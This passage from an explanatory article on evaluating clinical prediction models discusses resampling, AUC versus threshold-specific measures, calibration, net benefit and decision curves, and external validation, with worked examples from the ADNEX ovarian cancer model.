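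The case for undersampling is stronger when many models, each trained on a different undersampled set, are combined, because together they use more of the discarded patients. These ensembles were among the best performers in *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, although undersampling alone did poorly. A survey, *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), suggests that the advantage of oversampling depends on the task and may be shrinking as the underlying methods improve. For a model that outputs a risk, the sensible default is to skip resampling and choose a suitable threshold. Developers who do resample should recalibrate on patients at the natural prevalence and show that the AUC is still higher than without resampling.

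### Resampled test sets

Resampling the test set as well hides these problems. A model trained on balanced data gives the average patient a risk of about 50%. Half the patients in a balanced test set have the condition, so the predictions look accurate, and the error appears only when the model is used in a clinic.

Duplicating patients also makes the results look more certain than they are. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 on a test set of 20 patients with the condition and 980 without. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the 95% interval is 0.74 to 0.96. Copying the 20 patients until there are 980 narrows the interval to 0.83 to 0.87, although the copies add no new information about the condition. Artificial patients from SMOTE cause the same false precision, and they may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. Oversampling before splitting the data also leaks information between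 the training and test sets.

Andersen and colleagues resampled only the training data and kept every test set at its original prevalence, which let them see that the predicted risks were too high.

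## What does the AUC hide about the threshold a clinic would use?

Even when measured on the right patients at the natural prevalence, an AUC summarises every threshold, while a clinic acts at one. The AUC equals the model's average sensitivity over all specificities from 0% to 100%, and measures how well the model ranks patients. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV at a single threshold are more practical because they show what happens to patients if clinicians act at that score. A developer comparing methods before anyone has settled how the model will be used has good reason to look at the AUC, but a hospital about to switch on an alert needs figures at its own threshold.

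### Two models with an AUC of 0.85

Suppose models A and B both have an AUC of 0.85. In both, the scores of patients without the condition follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Patients with the condition have a mean score of 1.47 and a standard deviation of 1 under model A, and a mean of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 2 under model B. The wider spread under model B could arise if the disease had a severe form that is easy to spot and a mild form that resembles good health.

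| Specificity | Sensitivity, model A | Sensitivity, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 43% | 63% |
| 90% | 57% | 70% |
| 73% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 93% | 88% |

At 95% specificity, the threshold is 1.645. This is slightly above model A's mean score for patients with the condition, so model A flags fewer than half of them. It is well below model B's mean for these patients, so model B flags most of them. At 50% specificity, the threshold is 0, and model B misses more patients with the condition than model A does because its scores are more spread out.

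Among 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 2%, 200 have the condition. At 95% specificity, either model raises 490 false alarms, but A finds 86 cases and B finds 126. At 50% specificity, either raises 4,900 false alarms, but A misses 14 cases and B misses 25. B therefore suits a clinic choosing patients for a risky procedure, and A suits one running a cheap first screen. Both models have an AUC of 0.85, so the AUC can't help either clinic choose. More than half of that 0.85 comes from specificities below 50%, where the model flags most of the people who don't have the condition.

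Curves don't always cross like this. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compared large pretrained networks that read heart tracings, and they ranked in the same order by AUC and by specificity at 80% sensitivity. That is reassuring about those networks, but a check at one point can miss a crossing. Models A and B would look interchangeable at 80% sensitivity, where their specificities are 73% and 74%.

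### A threshold based on harms

A threshold expresses how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case. Suppose that acting on a patient who has the condition does a certain amount of good, and acting on a patient who doesn't have it does a certain amount of harm. For a patient with risk p, the expected good is p × benefit and the expected harm is (1 − p) × harm. The two are equal when p is

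threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, put the harm of an unnecessary ovarian operation at 5 and the benefit of a timely one at 80, which gives a threshold of 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 6%. The formula doesn't include prevalence, but it assumes that the predicted risks are accurate. If a model predicts a 3% risk for patients whose true risk is 8%, they won't be offered surgery even though their true risk is above the threshold.

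The same model can need different thresholds for different decisions. Wynants and colleagues point out that the threshold should be higher for surgery than for an MRI scan, and that false alarms do more harm when waiting lists are long, because they delay other patients' care. They recommend reporting results at several thresholds, because sensitivity changes with the threshold. For the ovarian tumour model, sensitivity fell from 98% at a threshold of 6% to 76% at 50%.

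Experts sometimes disagree about the threshold itself. Doctors can offer tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, and published risk thresholds for doing so include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) compared four models by their average harm from false positives and false negatives over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. The best was a version of XGBoost adapted to a 2% threshold, with an AUC of 0.591. Two logistic regressions had slightly higher AUCs (0.601 and 0.606), and the adapted model was the worst of the four when the average covered every possible threshold. All four ranked women poorly, but choosing by AUC would have meant using a worse model for this decision.

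### Thresholds chosen for other reasons

Many software packages use a 50% threshold unless the user changes it. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) also uses a fixed 50% threshold to measure the sensitivity of language models not trained for the task. By the formula above, 50% is right only if a false alarm does as much harm as catching a case does good. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) adds the condition that the two groups are about equal in size, but this is unnecessary if the predicted risks are accurate.

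Another common choice is the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives the two error rates equal weight. Among 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 2%, one percentage point of sensitivity is 2 patients and one point of specificity is 98, so a missed case counts as much as 49 false alarms. At a prevalence of 50%, it counts as much as one. Van Calster and colleagues note that the method in effect sets the threshold at the prevalence, which need not reflect the harm either error does to a patient. Of models A and B, B has the highest Youden index, at a specificity of 90%. It misses 30% of cases there, so it would not suit a clinic that wanted a first screen to miss hardly any.

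Researchers often choose the threshold that performs best on the test set, which also makes the result unstable. On the invented ward of ten patients, the Youden index is highest at a threshold of 30%, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83%. If the predicted risk for just one patient, D, had been 24% instead of 30%, the best threshold would have been 12%, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%. The reported figures are also too optimistic, for the same reason that the best of ten models looks better than it is. Wynants and colleagues warn that they tend to fall in a new sample, especially when the original study was small.

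The remedy is to fix the threshold before looking at the test results. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a large collection of heart tracings, chose its thresholds on separate validation data and applied them unchanged to the test set. This makes the test fair, but the thresholds were chosen by F1, so they still don't reflect the harms of false alarms and missed diagnoses.

Even a properly chosen threshold may be unsuitable for guiding clinical decisions. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in neurocritical care. In another data set, nearly 70% of the patients classified as high risk at the model's threshold survived to leave hospital. The paper calls the threshold descriptive and warns against using it to limit treatment.

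### The dispute over rare outcomes

Some researchers consider AUC misleading when few patients have the condition. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give a small example in which sensitivity and specificity both stay at 60%, but the PPV falls from 60% to 33% when the share of patients with the condition falls from half to a quarter. The point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the same in both cases, and they argue that a good curve will lead readers to wrongly expect most flags to be right.

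They recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold falls. The area under it is about equal to the prevalence for a model that scores patients at random, and 1 for a perfect model. Some papers still claim that AUC misleads for rare outcomes, such as *VAE-Inf* (2026). *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* argues more mildly for reporting the areas under both curves, since a model can have a high AUC and a low PPV among the patients it ranks highest.

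Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUC is incomplete but not misleading, because it measures ranking and was never meant to reflect harms. They argue that a disease's rarity alone is no reason to change the measure, because the relative harm of false positives and false negatives depends on the decision, not on how common the disease is in the population. They also object that the precision-recall curve leaves out true negatives, the people the model correctly spares a test or treatment. They make an exception for tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives can't be counted.

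Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated the same classifiers at several prevalences in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. The AUC stayed the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the prevalence from that area, or dividing by it, did not make the results comparable across prevalences. Models A and B behave the same way.

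| Prevalence | AUC, both models | Precision-recall area, model A | Precision-recall area, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

Model A's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold are the same in both rows, so the model did not get worse. The gap between the models at 2% is informative, though, because it reflects B's advantage among the highest scores.

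McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out mathematically where that preference comes from. AUC gives every false positive the same weight, while the precision-recall area gives a false positive more weight when few patients score that high or higher. In the ward of ten, B and F stayed well but rank just above C and G, who deteriorated. Swapping either B with C or F with G raises the AUC from 0.79 to 0.83. Swapping B and C raises the precision-recall area (calculated as average precision) from 0.75 to 0.83, but swapping F and G raises it only to 0.77. A ward that wants to miss nobody would benefit more from swapping F and G, because it could then catch all four deteriorating patients with six flags instead of seven.

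McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUC when missing a case is a serious error, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when a false positive is, as in picking molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They found that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which the condition is more common. In simulations with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, choosing models by the precision-recall area mainly improved the ranking in the 5% group, and in one version worsened it in the 1% group. On four real data sets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew as the prevalences diverged.

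They then used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for rare outcomes. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it.

Mathematically, rarity alone does not make the precision-recall area the better measure, but Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that readers misjudge what a good AUC means for a rare condition. At 95% specificity and a prevalence of 2%, models A and B have PPVs of only 15% and 20%. Authors can show this by reporting the PPV at the intended threshold. A precision-recall area of 0.52 doesn't reveal it either, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, argues that neither area reflects the burden of false alarms. If staff can see only ten patients a day, the share of the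 model's ten highest-ranked patients who have the condition is more useful than any area.

### F1

F1 combines PPV and sensitivity at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (patients flagged + patients with the condition)

Suppose a model flags 40 of 50 patients with the condition and raises 40 false alarms. Its F1 is 80 ÷ 130, or 0.62, regardless of how many people without the condition the clinic saw. If the clinic saw 50 such people, the model's specificity is 20%, and if it saw 9,950, the specificity is 99.6%.

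*Mathematics of Data Science* calls choosing the threshold with the highest F1 a pragmatic option when nobody knows the harms, but this method still implies a weighting of the harms, and that weighting changes with the model's performance. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged patients and actual cases. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. A model whose best F1 is 0.4 therefore gets a threshold of 20%, and a better model with a best F1 of 0.8 gets 40%, although a missed case is just as harmful with either model.

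### Partial AUC

Partial AUC measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part where specificity is above 90%. Over that range, model A has an average sensitivity of about 40% and model B about 61%, so partial AUC distinguishes two models that the full AUC cannot. Richardson and colleagues showed that it also distinguished a simulated pair of models, and their partial AUC, unlike the precision-recall area, did not change with prevalence.

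The range for a partial AUC is hard to justify. Among 1,000 patients, a minimum specificity of 90% allows up to 50 false alarms if 500 patients have the condition, and up to 99 if only 10 do. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that such limits have no basis in decision theory, because the acceptable specificity depends on prevalence and sensitivity. A team could also choose the range that makes its model look best after seeing the results. If a clinic knows roughly which thresholds it would use, the sensitivity and PPV at a few of them are easier to interpret than an average over the range.

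### Measures that reward wrong probabilities

A model can also improve its accuracy and F1 by giving wrong risks. Suppose 100 patients have a true risk of 60%, another 100 have a true risk of 15%, and the clinic treats anyone at 10% or above. One model predicts these risks correctly and flags everyone. Another predicts half of each risk, 30% and 7.5%, so it flags only the first group, yet it scores higher on both measures.

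| | Correct risks | Halved risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 0 | 15 |
| False alarms | 125 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 72.5% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Patients do better with the correct risks, even though the halved risks score much better on both measures. A threshold of 10% means that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. The halved risks avoid 85 false alarms but miss 15 cases, which are as bad as 135 false alarms. Accuracy does not reflect this because it counts both kinds of error equally.

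Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the true ones. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%. Van Calster and colleagues tested 32 measures on 2,000 simulated data sets with a threshold of 10%. The true probabilities had an accuracy of 41%. A distorted model, which divided every risk below 50% by ten and pushed the higher ones towards 100%, had an accuracy of 74%, but its net benefit was less than half that of the true probabilities. The same effect can occur in real data. When the researchers corrected the ovarian tumour model's risks, which had been too low, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69% and its F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, while its AUC and net benefit barely changed.

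They also ask that a measure either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the harms of errors. F1 is the only one of the 32 measures that fails both criteria in the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Sensitivity and specificity are improper on their own, since flagging everyone gives 100% sensitivity, so the researchers accept them only together, as a supplement to other measures.

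The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). It is a proper measure, and lower scores are better. In the 200-patient example, it is 0.18 for the correct risks and 0.23 for the halved ones. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that fewer than 15% used measures of this kind. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUC was the most common at the third, which is devoted to health.

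AUC is only weakly proper. Wrong probabilities cannot have a higher AUC on average than the true ones, but they can have the same AUC, as the halved risks do in the 200-patient example.

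## Are the predicted risks right, and does acting on them beat a simple rule?

Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, so a clinic that acts at a fixed risk threshold has to check separately whether the risks are correct. Even correct risks may not improve care, because a simple rule such as "operate on everyone" may do just as well. Calibration measures are used to check the risks, and net benefit is used to compare decisions based on the model with the simple rule.

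### Checking the risks

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected number of cases is the sum of all the predicted risks. On the invented ward of ten patients, the risks add up to 2.92, but four patients deteriorated, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 2.92, or 1.37. A ratio above 1 means that the risks are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too high. (With only ten patients, 1.37 could easily be chance.)

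Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women. The predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The ratio of observed to predicted cancers was 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 1.29.

Individual predicted risks can be wrong even when the ratio is 1, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives half its patients a risk of 90% and the other half 10%, when the true risks are 75% and 25%. The ratio is 1, but the predictions are too extreme. The calibration slope measures this. Researchers get it by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the logarithm of the predicted odds. Here the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for the first half when the true odds are 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the slope is 0.5.

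A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as they usually are in an overfitted model, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so its risks were about as spread out as they should be, but too low overall.

The calibration plot gives the most detail. It shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the condition on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is well calibrated, and above it where the model underestimates risk. Many papers sort patients into ten equal-sized groups and plot one point for each, but the plot then depends on how the groups are formed, and one group can mix patients with very different risks. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve with a confidence band. ADNEX's curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, by about 9 percentage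 points on average.

Some papers report the Hosmer-Lemeshow test instead, which gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the points lie on the diagonal. A model can pass the test in a small study because there are too few patients to detect an error, and fail it in a very large study because of a trivial error. The p-value also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

Even a perfect calibration plot shows only that predictions are right on average. If a model predicts a 20% risk for a group of women, but the true risk is 10% for those who are premenopausal and 30% for those who are postmenopausal, the plot can look fine while every prediction for the group is wrong. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues also drew separate plots by menopausal status, though they consider it practically impossible for a model to be right for every combination of predictors.

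Researchers often skip these checks. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies that tested ADNEX on new patients. Of these, 72% reported an AUC, but only four (9%) reported calibration. The reviewers could pool the AUCs, which averaged 0.93, but not the calibration results.

Good calibration at one hospital also doesn't guarantee good calibration at another. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more a hospital's patients differed from those used to build a model, the worse the model's calibration tended to be.

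### From harms to net benefit

Net benefit starts from the same two quantities as the threshold formula, the benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition and the harm of acting on one who doesn't. The total good that a model does is

benefit × true positives − harm × false positives

Dividing this by the number of patients gives a measure that goes back to the logician Charles Peirce, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*. Dividing by the benefit as well leaves only the ratio of harm to benefit. Because the threshold t equals harm ÷ (harm + benefit), that ratio is t ÷ (1 − t), and so

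net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Net benefit counts each false positive as one ninth of a true positive at a threshold of 10%, and as one quarter at 20%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a trader who earns in one currency and spends in another, and must convert the spending before calculating profit. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no false positives. The formula has no separate term for missed cases because each one already reduces the number of true positives.

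Researchers compare the model with two policies. "Treat none" has no true or false positives, so its net benefit is 0. "Treat all" makes every case a true positive and everyone else a false positive, so its net benefit is prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t ÷ (1 − t). "Treat" can mean any action the model is supposed to guide, such as a biopsy or a referral.

### ADNEX at a 10% threshold

All 894 women were due to have surgery, so "treat" here means advanced rather than conservative surgery.

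| Policy | Women with cancer who get advanced surgery | Women without cancer who get advanced surgery | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery if ADNEX gives 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |

For ADNEX, the calculation is 414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) × 1/9, or 0.463 − 0.020. The gain over giving every woman advanced surgery is 0.014, or about 1.4 net true positives per 100 women.

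Counting the women whom the two policies treat differently gives the same result. ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours an advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers are as bad as 180 unnecessary operations, which leaves a net saving of 116. This is as good as avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any cancers. Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the result this way when the usual policy is to treat everyone.

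ADNEX gains only 1.4 per 100 despite its AUC of 0.91 because nearly half the women had cancer and the threshold is low, which makes advanced surgery for everyone hard to beat. Even a perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.485, only 0.057 more than that policy, and ADNEX achieves about a quarter of that gain.

In a clinic where few patients have cancer, acting on nobody can be a better simple rule than acting on everyone. *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage* reports on National Health Service diagnostic clinics in England. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 92.3%, a specificity of 88.7% and a PPV of 26.7%, consistent with 12 of 13 cancers found and 33 false alarms among 306 patients. Acting on everyone there would have a net benefit of −0.064, compared with zero for acting on nobody and 0.027 for ADNEX, out of a possible 0.042.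 These estimates are rough because there were only 13 cancers, and 10% may not be the right threshold for decisions in such clinics.

### The decision curve

Because doctors disagree about thresholds, researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of them. This plot, called a decision curve, includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%, over which the line for treating everyone falls steeply.

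| Threshold | False alarms worth accepting per cancer found | Net benefit of advanced surgery for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.458 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.428 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.357 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.142 |

The line reaches zero at a threshold of 49%, which equals the prevalence. ADNEX's curve is above both lines at all thresholds from 5% to 40%, so any surgeon with a threshold in that range would do better with the model than with either policy.

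A decision curve's height at one threshold isn't comparable with its height at another, because net benefit always gives a correctly identified case a weight of 1, while the weight of a correctly spared patient changes with the threshold (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, 2025). The useful comparison is the gap between curves at the same threshold.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives two checks that are equivalent to comparing net benefit but don't require calculating it. A model beats treating no one if the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who have the condition is below the threshold. At a 10% threshold, 72% of the women ADNEX flagged had cancer, as did 20 of the 316 it didn't flag (6%), so the model passes both checks.

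Miscalibration can make a model less useful than a simple rule. If its predicted risks are too low, patients who should be treated fall below the treatment threshold, and the unflagged group may contain so many cases that treating everyone would be better. If its predicted risks are too high, the flagged group may contain so few cases that treating no one would be better.

In *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models*, Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) evaluated ROMA, another model for ovarian cancer, in the same 894 women. ROMA had an AUC of 0.85, but it underestimated the risk and had no clinical utility at thresholds below 27%. By Hoessly's check, at least one in ten of the women ROMA gave a risk below 10% had cancer, so surgeons using a 10% threshold would have done at least as well by giving everyone advanced surgery.

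The Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), a score from 1990 that some national guidelines still recommend, has a similar problem. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025), in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, pooled studies that tested both models on the same patients. The AUC was 0.85 for RMI and 0.92 for ADNEX. The estimated chance of beating both simple policies in a new centre was 15% for RMI and 96% for ADNEX.

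At its usual cut-off, RMI is worse than referring everyone if doctors would accept nine false alarms to catch one cancer. That cut-off gives a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 92%, which suits doctors who care more about avoiding false alarms. Among 100 women, 30 of whom have cancer, RMI misses about 12 cancers and spares about 64 women with benign tumours a referral. At nine false alarms per cancer, sparing those 64 women makes up for only about 7 missed cancers. Three of the reviewers belong to the group that developed ADNEX, although independent statisticians assessed that group's studies. Most of the studies also had a high risk of bias.

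### Recalibration

When a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, researchers can often correct the risks without rebuilding the model. The usual method is logistic recalibration, which uses the regression behind the calibration slope to convert each predicted risk into a corrected one. It keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC can't change.

ADNEX's slope was already close to 1, so its main problem was that its predicted odds were too low by a factor of about 2.2. Multiplying the odds by 2.2 turns a risk of 10% into about 20% and a risk of 5% into about 11%. Many women who were below the 10% threshold therefore moved above it.

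| | Original risks | Recalibrated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cancers found | 414 | 427 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms | 164 | 269 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 42% |
| PPV | 72% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration lowered accuracy, specificity and PPV, but it also moved 118 women over the 10% risk threshold at which surgeons would act. Of these women, 13 had cancer and 105 did not, which is about eight false alarms for each extra cancer found. That is just within the nine that surgeons accept, so the net benefit hardly changes.

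Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women they used to check it, and logistic recalibration always makes the ratio and the calibration slope equal to 1 in the patients used to fit it. The ratio of exactly 1.00 therefore doesn't show that the correction would work elsewhere. A hospital that recalibrates a model has to check the new risks on other patients.

Another measure, expected cost, can hide miscalibration. It adds up missed cancers and false alarms with weights of, say, 9 and 1, and uses whichever threshold gives the lowest total. For ADNEX, the expected cost was 0.355 both before and after recalibration, but the best threshold moved from 6% to 15%. Surgeons can't find the best threshold before they know the outcomes. If they act at 10% because they consider a missed cancer nine times as harmful as a false alarm, they need the predicted risks to be right.

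### Objections to net benefit

**It needs an agreed threshold.** *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* objects that the benefit and harm in the formula are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can use a model without a threshold. If a model gives a man a 40% risk of prostate cancer, the prediction can't guide the decision unless someone knows whether 40% is high enough for a biopsy. Doctors also don't need to measure benefit and harm separately. They only need to say how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one cancer.

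Trial results can sometimes determine the risk threshold for treatment. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the added risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

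Disagreement about the threshold matters only if it changes the conclusion. *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, a study of 966 patients in Denmark, favours a 15% threshold for ADNEX outside specialist hospitals, based on the balance between sensitivity and the number of referrals rather than a comparison of harms. That threshold is still well within the range where ADNEX beat both simple policies in the 894 women. For other models, the conclusion depends on the threshold. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a model for a common heart valve defect that beats treating everyone only at thresholds above about 23%, so a clinic that would act at 10% gains nothing from using it.

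The objection is strongest against papers that never choose a threshold range. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to the harms and benefits of a particular action. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model*, on patients with ulcerative colitis, reports that its model beat both simple policies at thresholds from 6% to 90% and cites this as evidence of clinical utility. But a 90% threshold makes sense only if an unnecessary intervention is nine times as bad as missing a patient at nutritional risk. The developers also drew the decision curve on their development data, so it tends to overstate the net benefit in new patients.

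**The basic net benefit formula leaves out the expense or burden of running the model**, although some models need an expensive scan or an invasive test. Researchers can account for this by asking how many patients they would be willing to give a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If surgeons would give 100 women a perfect version of ADNEX to find one cancer, they subtract 0.01, which leaves a gain of 0.004 over advanced surgery for everyone. If they would accept only 50, they subtract 0.02 and the gain disappears. The break-even point is about 69 women. ADNEX takes six of its nine predictors from an ultrasound scan, so it adds little burden for women who are having the scan anyway.

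**Net benefit is usually reported without a measure of uncertainty.** Vickers and colleagues defend this because they think a decision-maker should choose the option with the best expected result, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty, since an observed net benefit varies by chance like any other estimate. For ADNEX, the interval for the model's net benefit is 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for giving everyone advanced surgery. But both policies apply to the same women, so they should be compared using the interval for their difference. A rough calculation from the counts puts that interval at 0.4 to 2.5 net true positives per 100 women, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. A hospital can reasonably choose the policy with the higher estimated net benefit now and use the interval to decide whether to collect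 more data.

Net benefit is calculated from past patients, so it is a reliable guide only if they resemble the patients the model will be used on. In a case-control study, researchers choose the ratio of cases to controls, so net benefit calculated directly from the data doesn't reflect the real prevalence. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* shows how to correct for this in nested case-control studies by weighting the sampled patients.

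The calculation also assumes that clinicians follow the model and that treatment works as well as the threshold implies. Past treatment can distort the recorded outcomes too. Suppose doctors withheld treatment from patients who seemed likely to die, and more of those patients died as a result. A model trained on their records would predict death for similar patients and appear to be right. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that models can keep good discrimination and calibration after deployment while harming patients through such self-fulfilling predictions.

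Defenders of net benefit can reply that it is easy to calculate and can rule out a model such as ROMA, at a 10% threshold, before anyone pays for a trial. The problem of past treatment also affects some models much less than others. An ovarian tumour is already benign or malignant when the surgeon chooses the operation, so the choice can't change the outcome that ADNEX predicts. A model that predicts death after surgery is more affected, because the choice of treatment can change whether the patient dies.

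## How far does performance fall in other hospitals and later years?

Every measure so far, from AUC to net benefit, describes a model's performance only on the patients in the test set. A hospital considering a model wants to know how well it will perform on the hospital's own patients next year. External validation comes closer to answering that, because researchers apply the model unchanged to patients from another place, period or setting.

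### Another place, a later period, a different setting

Geographical validation tests a model on patients from other hospitals, regions or countries, and temporal validation tests it on later patients from the same hospitals. Researchers can also deliberately change the setting or population, for example by testing a model developed in specialist hospitals on general practice patients, or a model developed for adults on children.

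A temporal test, which uses later patients from the same hospital, is usually the easiest to pass because the laboratory, record system and type of patient are often unchanged. Riley and colleagues use "reproducibility" for a model's performance on patients like those it was built from, and "transportability" for its performance on a different population. Papers use the label "external validation" for both.

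Some teams run a temporal test by splitting their own data by date, which Collins and colleagues advise against. A model built on the older patients is already somewhat out of date, while testing a model built on the newer ones shows how it would have done in the past.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Teams with data from several sites can instead use internal–external validation, a form of cross-validation that holds out a whole hospital or region each time. Seven hospitals give seven AUCs, and their spread is as informative as their average.

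The UK model for covid-19 deterioration had nearly the same AUC in all nine regions, but other models have transferred less well. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* describes models that identify the cause of respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. Their average AUC was 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 when each hospital in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The hospitals share a province, a testing protocol and a time period, so the fall could be larger elsewhere.

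*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 328 dialysis patients at four Chinese centres. Its model identifies patients whose actual medicine use differs from their prescriptions, based on where they live, their income and their beliefs about medicines. The apparent AUC was 0.723, and bootstrap correction for optimism reduced it to 0.701. Testing the model on each centre in turn, after fitting it to the other three, gave an AUC of 0.601. That figure is imprecise because only 72 patients had no discrepancy, but its whole likely range (roughly 0.53 to 0.67 by Hanley and McNeil's formula) is below 0.70.

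### Intensive-care models

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covers 572 studies of machine-learning models that give early warning of deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model at a hospital that had supplied no development data, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to about 24% in the most recent years.

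Of those 84 studies, 82 reported an AUC. On average, AUC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in internal validation (interval 0.027 to 0.052). The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, with a largest fall of 0.391, and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The average fall is smaller than the typical fall of about 0.05, probably because the reviewers' method gives less weight to small studies and extreme results.

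A fall of 0.037 in AUC is large enough to matter. If the AUC of model A from the threshold example fell from 0.85 to 0.81, its sensitivity at 90% specificity would fall from 57% to 49%. Rockenschaub and colleagues also cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which AUCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on a score that rewarded timely warnings, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all.

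Part of the average fall probably comes from how the reviewers chose algorithms, not from the new hospitals. When a study compared several, they used the one with the best internal result, which tends to be partly due to luck.

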